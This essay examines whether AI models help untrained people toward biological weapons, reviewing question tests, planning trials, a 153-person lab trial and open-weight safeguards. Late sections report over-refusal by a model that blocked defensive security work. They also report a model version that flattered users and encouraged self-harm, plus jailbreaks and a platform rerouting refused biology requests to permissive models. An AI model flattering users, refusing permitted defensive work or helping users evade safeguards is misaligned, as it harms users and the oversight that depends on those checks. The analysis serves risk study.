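Aum's sarin attack shows that a private group with graduates and money can make an unconventional weapon that kills, though the case is sometimes cited as reassurance that terrorists cannot. It is much weaker evidence about a person with neither. Transformer estimates that the attack could have killed hundreds of people, and possibly thousands, if the group had carried out its original plan for releasing the sarin. The researcher David Manheim told the magazine that the group had not worked out where or how to release it. If this account is right, poor planning partly limited the deaths. Planning depends more on information than on laboratory skill, so the usual argument about tacit knowledge is less reassuring there.

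### Different weapons, different barriers

A nuclear weapons programme needs both fissile material and specialised skill, and each is a large barrier. Producing the material takes expensive, distinctive facilities that other countries can often detect. Biological weapons have no equivalent material barrier, so lack of skill is a more important barrier for them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that experience with one organism may help little with another, so groups that switch organisms after a failure often have to start again.

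| Weapon class | Main barrier | What better explanations could change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material, then engineering skill | Some design work, but not access to the material |
| Biological | Skill with living organisms, and teamwork | Potentially a lot, if explanations can replace practice |
| Chemical | Controlled ingredients and trained chemists | Some of the training, but not the ingredients |
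| Radiological | Access to strong radioactive sources | Little |

These are differences of degree, since governments also control dangerous pathogens and nuclear engineers also need years of training. Dennis estimates that American laboratories take roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. Still, the comparison explains why arguments about AI concentrate on biology. A downloadable model might contain part of what a biologist knows, while a nuclear weapon would still require material such as enriched uranium.

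### The challenge from Brent and McKelvey

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think AI developers have been too reassured by this history. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper published by the American research organisation RAND, they argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and on inadequate tests of what models can do. They think this makes the eventual use of biological weapons more likely.

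A Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, which the thesis might seem to rule out. Brent and McKelvey used his case, along with earlier efforts to write down how scientists produce viruses, to identify what makes a technical project succeed. They argue that a language model can put these elements into words. If so, a motivated person could get from a model much of the guidance that people once assumed only a teacher could give.

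They then talked with three models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology task, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw it. All three are well behind the best models of 2026, so the paper is hard to dismiss as speculation about the future.

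The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it first appears. It involved a conventional explosive rather than a weapon of mass destruction, and explosives, unlike biological agents, don't have to be kept alive. It is also a single success, and Brent and McKelvey can't say how strong the skill barrier was without knowing how many people tried something similar and gave up. The case does refute the strongest version of the thesis, that nobody can learn dangerous technical work without a teacher, but Collins, Dennis and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley don't hold that version.

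The conversations with the models show that two knowledgeable authors could obtain and recognise accurate answers. They don't show whether a novice would ask the same questions, notice a mistake and then do the work. Brent and McKelvey want better tests, built around the elements that make a project succeed, so that developers can assess more of this process before releasing a model. They accept that better tests alone may not prevent a catastrophe.

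Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) discusses the RAND paper and quotes two sceptics, though neither was formally replying to it. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says that unleashing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects more broadly that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad.

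Her objection is serious, but its strength depends on how often models are wrong. Patients without medical training can't check a doctor's advice either, and they usually do better by following it. If models made few important mistakes, or reliably helped users find them, it would matter much less that novices can't judge the advice. Researchers have begun to measure how much models help novices in real laboratories, which is a better way to settle the question than arguing further from Cold War history.

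### What an AI tutor could and could not supply

The dispute is partly about what "tacit" means. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers both knowledge that people have not put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can put into words. The first kind may only need someone to write it down, and an AI model could then pass it on like any other text.

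The table below lists Collins's five types of tacit knowledge. He was writing about visits between laboratories, so the last column extends his classification to an AI tutor.

| Type of knowledge | Why the instructions omit it | What an AI tutor could do in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Experts keep their tricks secret, or journals lack space | Find it, if somebody described it elsewhere |
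| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't know what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Ask questions and point out what beginners overlook |
| Ostensive | Someone has to show it or point to it | Little in text, perhaps more if the system can see the work |
| Unrecognised | Experts do something important without noticing | Little, until somebody notices it |
| Uncognizable | People cannot explain how they do it, as with speaking their first language | Little, because people learn it by imitation and practice |

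An AI tutor should therefore help most with the first two. It can gather facts scattered over many papers, explain them at the reader's level and answer the same question as often as needed. When something goes wrong, it can suggest causes and ways to tell them apart. Such suggestions might have helped the laser builders with the long wire, but only if somebody had recorded the cause of an earlier failure.

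Collins found that advisers who had not built the laser themselves could not help laboratories get it working. A language model has never built anything either, but it may have learned from thousands of written accounts, including accounts of failures, whereas those advisers had only their own limited experience. The comparison is a reason to test models with real users, but it is too weak to predict the results.

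AI could also weaken some of the barriers that come from working in groups. Iraq's scientists could not freely ask colleagues for help because their programme had to stay secret. One person with a capable model would need to recruit and trust fewer colleagues, and if the model ran on private hardware, no outside company would see the questions. But that person would lose a good team's extra hands, independent judgement and willingness to say that the plan isn't working, and a model might encourage a mistaken user instead of correcting them.

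An AI tutor also cannot supply materials, equipment or practice. The learner still has to do the work, often many times, and must recognise what is happening on the bench well enough to describe it, because a tutor given a wrong description will diagnose the wrong problem. George Mason University (2024), summarising Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's views, adds that new tools, including AI, create problems that require new forms of expertise to solve.

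She goes further in the podcast and doubts that a machine could ever judge whether cells look healthy, because she thinks the process will always need a human. This is the least convincing part of her case. Dennis describes how PCR, a common method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines they sold to laboratories. People still have to prepare the work and deal with failures, but they need far less skill than the pioneers did.

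Collins similarly found that difficult procedures become routine as scientists understand them better, share experience and package methods into ready-made equipment. An AI tutor might help skills that people can explain spread faster, and better equipment reduces the skill needed. A barrier that took a state programme five years to overcome in the 1970s may therefore be much lower today, even if no chatbot has taught anyone manual skills.

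## How much AI helps people without training: the experiments

Researchers have used three kinds of experiment to measure how much AI helps people without training. In question tests, people or models answer questions about laboratory work. In planning exercises, people write out how they would obtain a weapon, and experts grade the plans. In laboratory trials, people do the practical work. AI has helped novices a great deal with questions and considerably with written plans, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit. That trial was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit, and it used models from mid-2025.

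### Answering questions about virology

The best-known question test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in 2025. Its 322 questions cover troubleshooting in laboratory work with viruses and leave out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio wrote them so that nobody could simply look up the answers, so the test comes closer to measuring tacit knowledge than an ordinary exam does.

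A question of this type lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time on a question with four statements and about 0.1% of the time on one with ten, so a low score can still be well above chance.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, an American company that tests AI models and supplies training data. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 how the latest models scored on their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score for Beam, an open-weight model.

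| Who answered the VCT | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | Pool of 60 questions, up to 90 minutes each |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7% | Same pool and time limit |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.2% | Questions in their own specialities, 15–30 minutes each |
| Beam alone | 52% | Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions |
| Latest leading models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% | Question set not specified |

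The fairest comparison is between the two groups of novices, who had the same questions and the same time. The group without AI did little better than guessing, and the group with AI scored about five times as high. The comparison with experts is much weaker, because about three dozen virologists each took only part of the test and had at most a third of the novices' time. Novices with AI scored 28% and the virologists 22%, but this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot knows more virology than a virologist.

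Part of the gap between the assisted novices and the models alone also exists because the novices used models from 2025, while the scores of 55–61% come from newer ones. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in their own study, where models alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, compared with 25% for novices using models. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, so some probably rejected correct answers.

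Only ten people took the short-answer tests in this study, though each answered many questions. They had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, so they fit the definition of an untrained actor better than the "novices" in most company policies. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience did longer tasks on a computer. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from around 5% to over 17%.

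AI improved novices' results on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers gave both groups the main published source, and they did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the source removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of AI's benefit to novices comes from helping them find the relevant literature. A better search engine might provide some of the same benefit.

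The novices were also badly overconfident. When participants with AI said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without AI. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. But the novices with AI still gave far more correct answers than those without it, so the advice helped them even though they could not properly check it.

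In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI argue that a poor score on a multiple-choice test is reassuring, because a model that fails is unlikely to be much help. A high score is hard to interpret, because an expert has already described the problem in the right terms and listed the possible answers, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it.

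Models now beat experts on most public biology question tests, so developers can no longer point to low scores for reassurance. The tests are still inexpensive to repeat, and they are almost the only evaluations that allow comparisons across many models, including open-weight models whose developers publish few other results.

### Writing a plan

Planning exercises resemble real misuse more closely, because participants have to decide what to ask and combine the answers. *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first, a RAND red-team exercise in which 15 groups of three people played the part of attackers. Experts judged their plans, and those made with a language model were not significantly better or worse than those made with the internet alone.

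This result eased some early alarm about chatbots, but it was weak evidence. With 15 groups, a difference in the ability of two or three of them could hide a moderate effect of AI. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people should treat RAND's study, and another from around the same time, as guides for designing better research, not as conclusive. The experiment also dates from 2023, and today's models are far more capable.

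Anthropic ran a similar trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and got a very different result. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants with Opus 4 scored much higher, with a reported uplift of 2.53 times, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Ho and Berg give the internet group's baseline as 25%, which implies a score of about 63% for the Opus 4 group.

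Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 performed significantly better in these trials than both Google search and earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). The comparison with earlier models matters for marginal risk because those models were already available to anyone.

The figure of 2.53 is less precise than it looks because the groups were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a page from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, puts them at eight to ten people, so one unusually good or bad participant could noticeably change a group's average. Anthropic has not published the scoring rubric, partly for good reason, since a detailed list of what makes a plan better could help an attacker. But without it, outsiders can't tell whether a plan that scores 63% is nearly workable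 or still hopeless.

Hindustan Times describes later tests in which Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates access to newer models, including one called Mythos. Biologists with the models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than those with only the internet, but every protocol contained an error serious enough to make it fail in a real experiment. They were also much better able than a novice to catch the model's mistakes. A planning exercise can show that AI removes some errors, but a weapons effort fails if even one serious error remains.

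Few developers had run a planning trial. The Future of Life Institute reviewed seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The other six included DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which had all published the weights of large models, a step that cannot be reversed. According to Ho and Berg, Meta had run a text-based trial for its older Llama 3.

### How developers turn results into thresholds

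In response to its tests of Opus 4, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 could do this, but did not claim that it could.

The planning trial alone would not have been conclusive. Anthropic had written that a fivefold uplift would indicate significant additional risk, and Opus 4 achieved about half of that. Ho and Berg also point out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic had not explained the scale. Ho and Berg still think the company was largely justified, because its tests covered a fair part of the process of making a weapon and the results were no longer clearly reassuring.

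OpenAI's equivalent level, called "High", covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic now calls its corresponding threshold CB-1, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. Its more demanding threshold, CB-2, covers novel ones. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions during 2025 because none could rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

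A threshold of this kind requires a company to show that its model is safe. When the company announces that a model has reached the threshold, it means that the available tests can no longer show this. People may think it means that somebody has shown a novice building a weapon with the model, which nobody has. The lack of reassurance from tests is a sensible reason for caution if mistakes could kill many people, but it makes the thresholds poor evidence of how much danger a model adds.

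Companies also test their own models. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a danger creates extra work and may delay a product. This concern is weaker for the Opus 4 trial, because Anthropic's result led to more restrictions on its own model, and stronger for companies that publish no results for outsiders to check.

A precaution is also easier to accept when a company can reverse it. Anthropic added filters to Opus 4 that block a narrow class of dangerous biological information, and it could loosen them if later evidence is reassuring. An open-weight developer that can't rule out a danger has a harder choice among releasing the model anyway, training it differently and keeping it private.

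### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written tests leave out the physical work, which was central to the older argument about tacit knowledge. Before 2026, the few laboratory studies were either short or had ten participants or fewer. In one from 2024, Anthropic gave eight people fairly basic laboratory tasks and found no sign that Claude helped. Everybody did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic suggested that this might mean tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than many people think, but acknowledged that the study was too small and too easy to show much.

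*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Because of the random assignment, the groups were likely to be similar at the start, so a large difference at the end would probably have come from AI.

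The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training but no teacher, and the organisers gave them goals without instructions for reaching them. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples. Three core tasks together modelled the production of a virus. The virus was harmless, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish.

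The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Almost everyone had expected more participants to succeed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists were the furthest out, with medians of 30% and 40%, although there were only 17. Specialists who do this work every day may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

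After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters again estimated how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models heavily did no better than those who used them sparingly. Joe Torres, a senior author of the study, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

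The participants with AI nevertheless made more progress, doing better on four of the five tasks, including a warm-up task and an extension task outside the core sequence. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the group with AI had the higher completion rate on 21. They estimated the probability that AI gave a real advantage at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. With more time, some of these participants might have finished, but they might equally have got stuck at a later stage and produced nothing.

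Nine people with little experience completed the core sequence. Luca Righetti, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss this. Five of the nine did it without AI, so although the skill barrier was high, some beginners with the right equipment could get over it in two months using ordinary websites.

### What four successes against five can prove

The observed success rate in the trial was 0.79 times as high for AI users as for the others, but only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. Had one more person succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

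The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would have reduced success to about a quarter of the rate without AI, perhaps by misleading people. At the high end, it would have multiplied success by more than two and a half. If 6.6% is the correct rate for people with only the internet, the rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

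In groups of this size, chance could easily hide a benefit. Suppose AI doubled the success rate from 4% to 8%. On average, about three people would succeed without AI and about six with it, but the group with AI would still have fewer successes in about one trial out of ten.

The researchers had planned for many more successes. They assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. With the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

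To learn more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, where successes were more common, in a single statistical model. AI appeared more helpful in this analysis.

| What the researchers estimated | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence, from the counts alone | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Completing the core sequence, from the combined model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
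| Completing a typical task, from the combined model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The first and last intervals happen to have the same upper limit, but they estimate different quantities. The estimate of 1.42, often quoted in news reports and policy discussions, is for a typical single task, not the whole sequence. Under the combined model, the probability that AI helped at all with such a task is 85.5%. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It also assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for results on each to inform estimates for the others.

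The estimates make a very large effect unlikely. If the models of mid-2025 had made novices five times as likely to succeed, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. A modest improvement fits the data best, and a doubling remains possible. The trial doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help in a laboratory, but the estimate of 1.42 doesn't establish a benefit either.

### Whether real attackers would do better or worse

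The trial is easiest to criticise for using models that were soon outdated. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and newer ones arrived only near the end. By the time Active Site published its results about six months later, four more leading models with better biological abilities had appeared. Torres told Hindustan Times that the newer models seem to make fewer of the plausible mistakes that misled his participants. The team has scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

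Slow publication is a general problem with trials that involve people. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial of a medical language model tested one released 21 months earlier. By that standard, Active Site was fast. The forecasters also did not expect newer models to change the results much. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of AI users would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their earlier forecasts for this trial had been much too high, so they may have overcorrected.

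Another dispute concerns how well the participants used AI. Everyone had four hours of general training in using language models, and the AI group could use them only during sessions. A determined person might spend months learning what the models do well. In the question tests, novices using the models also did worse than the models did alone, so they could have used them better. But in the laboratory, participants who used AI more did no better, which makes it doubtful that more time with a chatbot would have been enough. However, participants chose how much to use it, and those who struggled most may have asked for the most help.

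The trial was easier than a real attempt would be in several respects. The organisers provided the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to hide what they were doing. The virus in the trial is generally considered easier to make than some dangerous ones. Half of the participants were studying or had studied a biological subject, so many of them were better prepared than an untrained person would be. These features probably raised the success rates of both groups. Their effect on the difference between the groups is less clear, since AI might also help people acquire materials, a stage that the trial left out.

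In other respects the trial was harder than a real attack would be. Participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home, and had no friends or colleagues to consult, while an attacker could work for a year and recruit someone with experience. Ho and Berg had warned before the trial that such studies could make the task too easy, by supplying infrastructure that attackers would lack, or too hard, by allowing much less time than a real attempt would take.

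Researchers have to use harmless stand-ins because producing parts of a biological weapon to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Anyone using the results therefore has to judge how well success with a harmless virus predicts success with a dangerous one. Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought the two were strongly connected.

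Most participants were students who received an hourly wage and a bonus for staying to the end. Somebody who wants to cause mass death might persist after failures that would make a paid volunteer give up. Such people are rare, though, and Transformer points out that they seldom have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. A trial cannot measure how many people would try on their own, and that number may affect the risk more than any difference between the two groups.

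The trial also leaves out people with more training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more from AI than novices. They know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If she is right, developers who focus on novices could miss the first group AI makes dangerous, although that group already faces a lower barrier without AI.

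### Hosted models as stand-ins for open ones

Active Site and Anthropic both tested hosted models, while the main question about open release is about models that people can download. This difference matters little as far as safeguards are concerned, because the models in the laboratory trial ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, and Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its planning trial. The results should therefore be a reasonable guide to an open-weight model of similar ability, which users can run without any outside filter.

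Safeguards did not seem to hinder novices much on ordinary hosted models either. In the question-test study, 89.6% of the participants who had AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. Most of those participants used models released before Opus 4 and its stricter filters, so the figure is probably lower now. As hosted models become better protected, the difference between using one and running an open-weight model privately should grow.

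Open-weight models have also overtaken the models in these experiments, at least on question tests. On a test about working with human pathogens, the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged 41% when they answered alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores on the same test for 13 models, ranging from 48.3% to 61%, with Beam the highest. The two teams may have used different questions from the test. Still, a person can now download a model that answers such questions better than the average hosted model of mid-2025 did. A high score can't establish whether that person would do any better in a laboratory.

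New laboratory trials could answer that question, but they take a long time. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Finding people to run it was a bigger obstacle than the cost, since four staff worked on it for more than a year. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the co-author proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, with quick question tests in between.

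A few months of extra risk between trials may be tolerable for a hosted model, but METR acknowledges that the proposal does not work for irreversible releases. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before publication.

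## What control is lost when weights are published, and which safeguards last

A company that hosts its own model can accept some uncertainty about laboratory trials, because it can watch how people use the model and tighten its controls later. Most of those controls run on the company's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards built into them.

### What becomes of each control

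A hosted model usually has several layers of protection. Its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers block requests and answers that look dangerous. The developer may also check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns across their conversations, ban people who break the rules and replace the model with a safer version.

| Control | On a hosted model | After someone downloads the weights |
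|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Comes with the weights, but users can remove it |
| Classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Account checks | Limit who can use the model | No account to check |
| Monitoring | Reveals patterns across conversations | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | End a user's access | The user keeps the files |
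| Updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only the users who want them |
| Data filtering | Leaves gaps in what the model knows | The gaps remain, though users can try to fill them |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifiers are worth publishing alongside an open model, even though anyone who runs the model can switch them off. A school or hospital that wants a safe system will leave them on. The French developer Mistral has released one such classifier, Shieldstral, as an open-weight model. Firms that host other companies' open models can also add classifiers and ban customers. But a customer refused by one host can try another or run the model privately, so these controls mainly stop people who lack the hardware or determination to do so.

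Losing the ability to update a model matters even when nobody intends harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies.

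Safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that when the non-profit Far.ai tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Publishing weights therefore adds less risk than it would if closed models were secure. But xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they know about it, and they can see who has been using it.

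### Five cases from Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows what a developer can learn by monitoring its users. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence that people may have used its products in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The five cases below all involve dual-use research. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

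| Research project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya virus, at a military institute | Classifiers blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Anthropic's weakest models gave mostly clerical help over several weeks |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules, mainly for painkillers | Claude helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
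| Redesigned toxins, for a national programme | Claude helped with the research and the progress reports |

The classifiers worked best on the cases Anthropic had designed them for. They blocked the chikungunya requests outright and kept the bird flu researcher from using the stronger models. They allowed the poxvirus application because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also let through most of the work on venoms and toxins, because the classifiers are meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these projects concerned new molecules that might become medicines.

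Monitoring let Anthropic connect requests that meant little on their own. The chikungunya application led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days and later changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

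The bans therefore disrupted the platform without stopping it, but the investigation produced information that governments might not otherwise have had. Private use of an open-weight model would have produced no such information. In a case outside biology from the same report, a consultant apparently working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's use of Claude but had no effect on the finished system, because it ran on a local model.

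The people in the biological cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. At least some of the bans were for using Claude from an unsupported country. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases involve evasion and worrying research, but they are not evidence that anyone was building a weapon.

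The five cases also make it harder to equate danger with lack of training. A virologist with a laboratory already has the skills and materials that novices lack, so modest help from a model might go further than it would for a novice. Anthropic's older safeguards focused on novices because its 2025 models were too weak to help experts much, and the company says it can no longer be sure of that for its newest models. But the cases can't show how often novices try to misuse Claude, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate difficult judgements, and a novice who openly asks for a weapon is easy to block.

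Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users whose accounts and institutions they have checked. This conclusion suits a company that sells hosted access, but the poxvirus and toxin cases support it. *BioTIER* (2026), a proposal for testing how models handle biological requests, notes, however, that there is little guidance on how to give verified researchers controlled access, because most policies assume a model is either public or private.

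### What testers found in open-weight models

RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who led the team, said in an interview that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of leading models. Her team also found that the safeguards were easy and cheap to remove.

Guerra called getting information from a model "one small step" on the long pathway to an attack. She said researchers find it very hard to test the risk from beginning to end, so they rely on snapshots of particular stages. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she said AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

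Her caution is consistent with the laboratory trial, in which few novices finished the work. In other areas, an offender needs little more than information or software. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that people will alter and share open models for harmful purposes when the model alone is enough. It is a poor guide to how quickly people could misuse open models in biology, because making this material requires no laboratory.

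The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems. According to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months in cybersecurity and biology. It refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test on it, the same problem that had frustrated Hugging Face's defenders.

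CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed. They let the model help develop cyberattacks but blocked some other requests. The two results can both be right, because refusal rates depend on what the testers ask. A dual-use biology question may also have a good purpose, so answering it is not necessarily a failure. CAISI adds that anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts, so the disagreement matters most for people who use GLM-5.2 through a host.

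### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. Other estimates vary with the date and the subject.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| Earlier studies cited by Casper and colleagues | General capability | 6–12 months |
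| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall | About 6 months between releases |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cybersecurity | About 4 months between releases |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

The last figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These estimates give a rough date for when open models might have reached the level that worried developers of hosted models. Anthropic activated its stricter protections in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that summer. Open-weight models would have caught up by autumn 2025 with a four-month lag, or by mid-2026 with a twelve-month lag. Both dates have passed, so open models would have reached that level under either estimate, provided that the general lag holds in biology.

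It may not hold. A general index combines many subjects, so an open developer that concentrates on programming could keep pace overall while falling behind in biology. Differences can also be much larger on the hardest tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and British test of Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. The most serious outcome was running the model's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did it on an average of 20 tasks.

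Biology tests may understate the gap between open and closed models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test tasks no longer reveal much about what models can do, and that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. If open and closed models both do well on the easy questions, an average score could make them look closer than they are.

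Distillation (training on another model's outputs) could keep the gap small. Anthropic says its research found that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology, because general reasoning improves performance in many subjects. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic has an interest in emphasising this danger because it is fighting companies that copy its models, but the mechanism is plausible.

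SaferAI's results and the scores on pathogen questions discussed earlier suggest that open models have caught up with the hosted models of mid-2025 on written biology tasks. Nobody has shown the same for practical help in a laboratory. The thresholds were also precautionary. It is therefore just as uncertain how much an open model that matches Opus 4 would help novices, but its developer has fewer ways to respond than the developer of a hosted model.

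### Removing the knowledge before training

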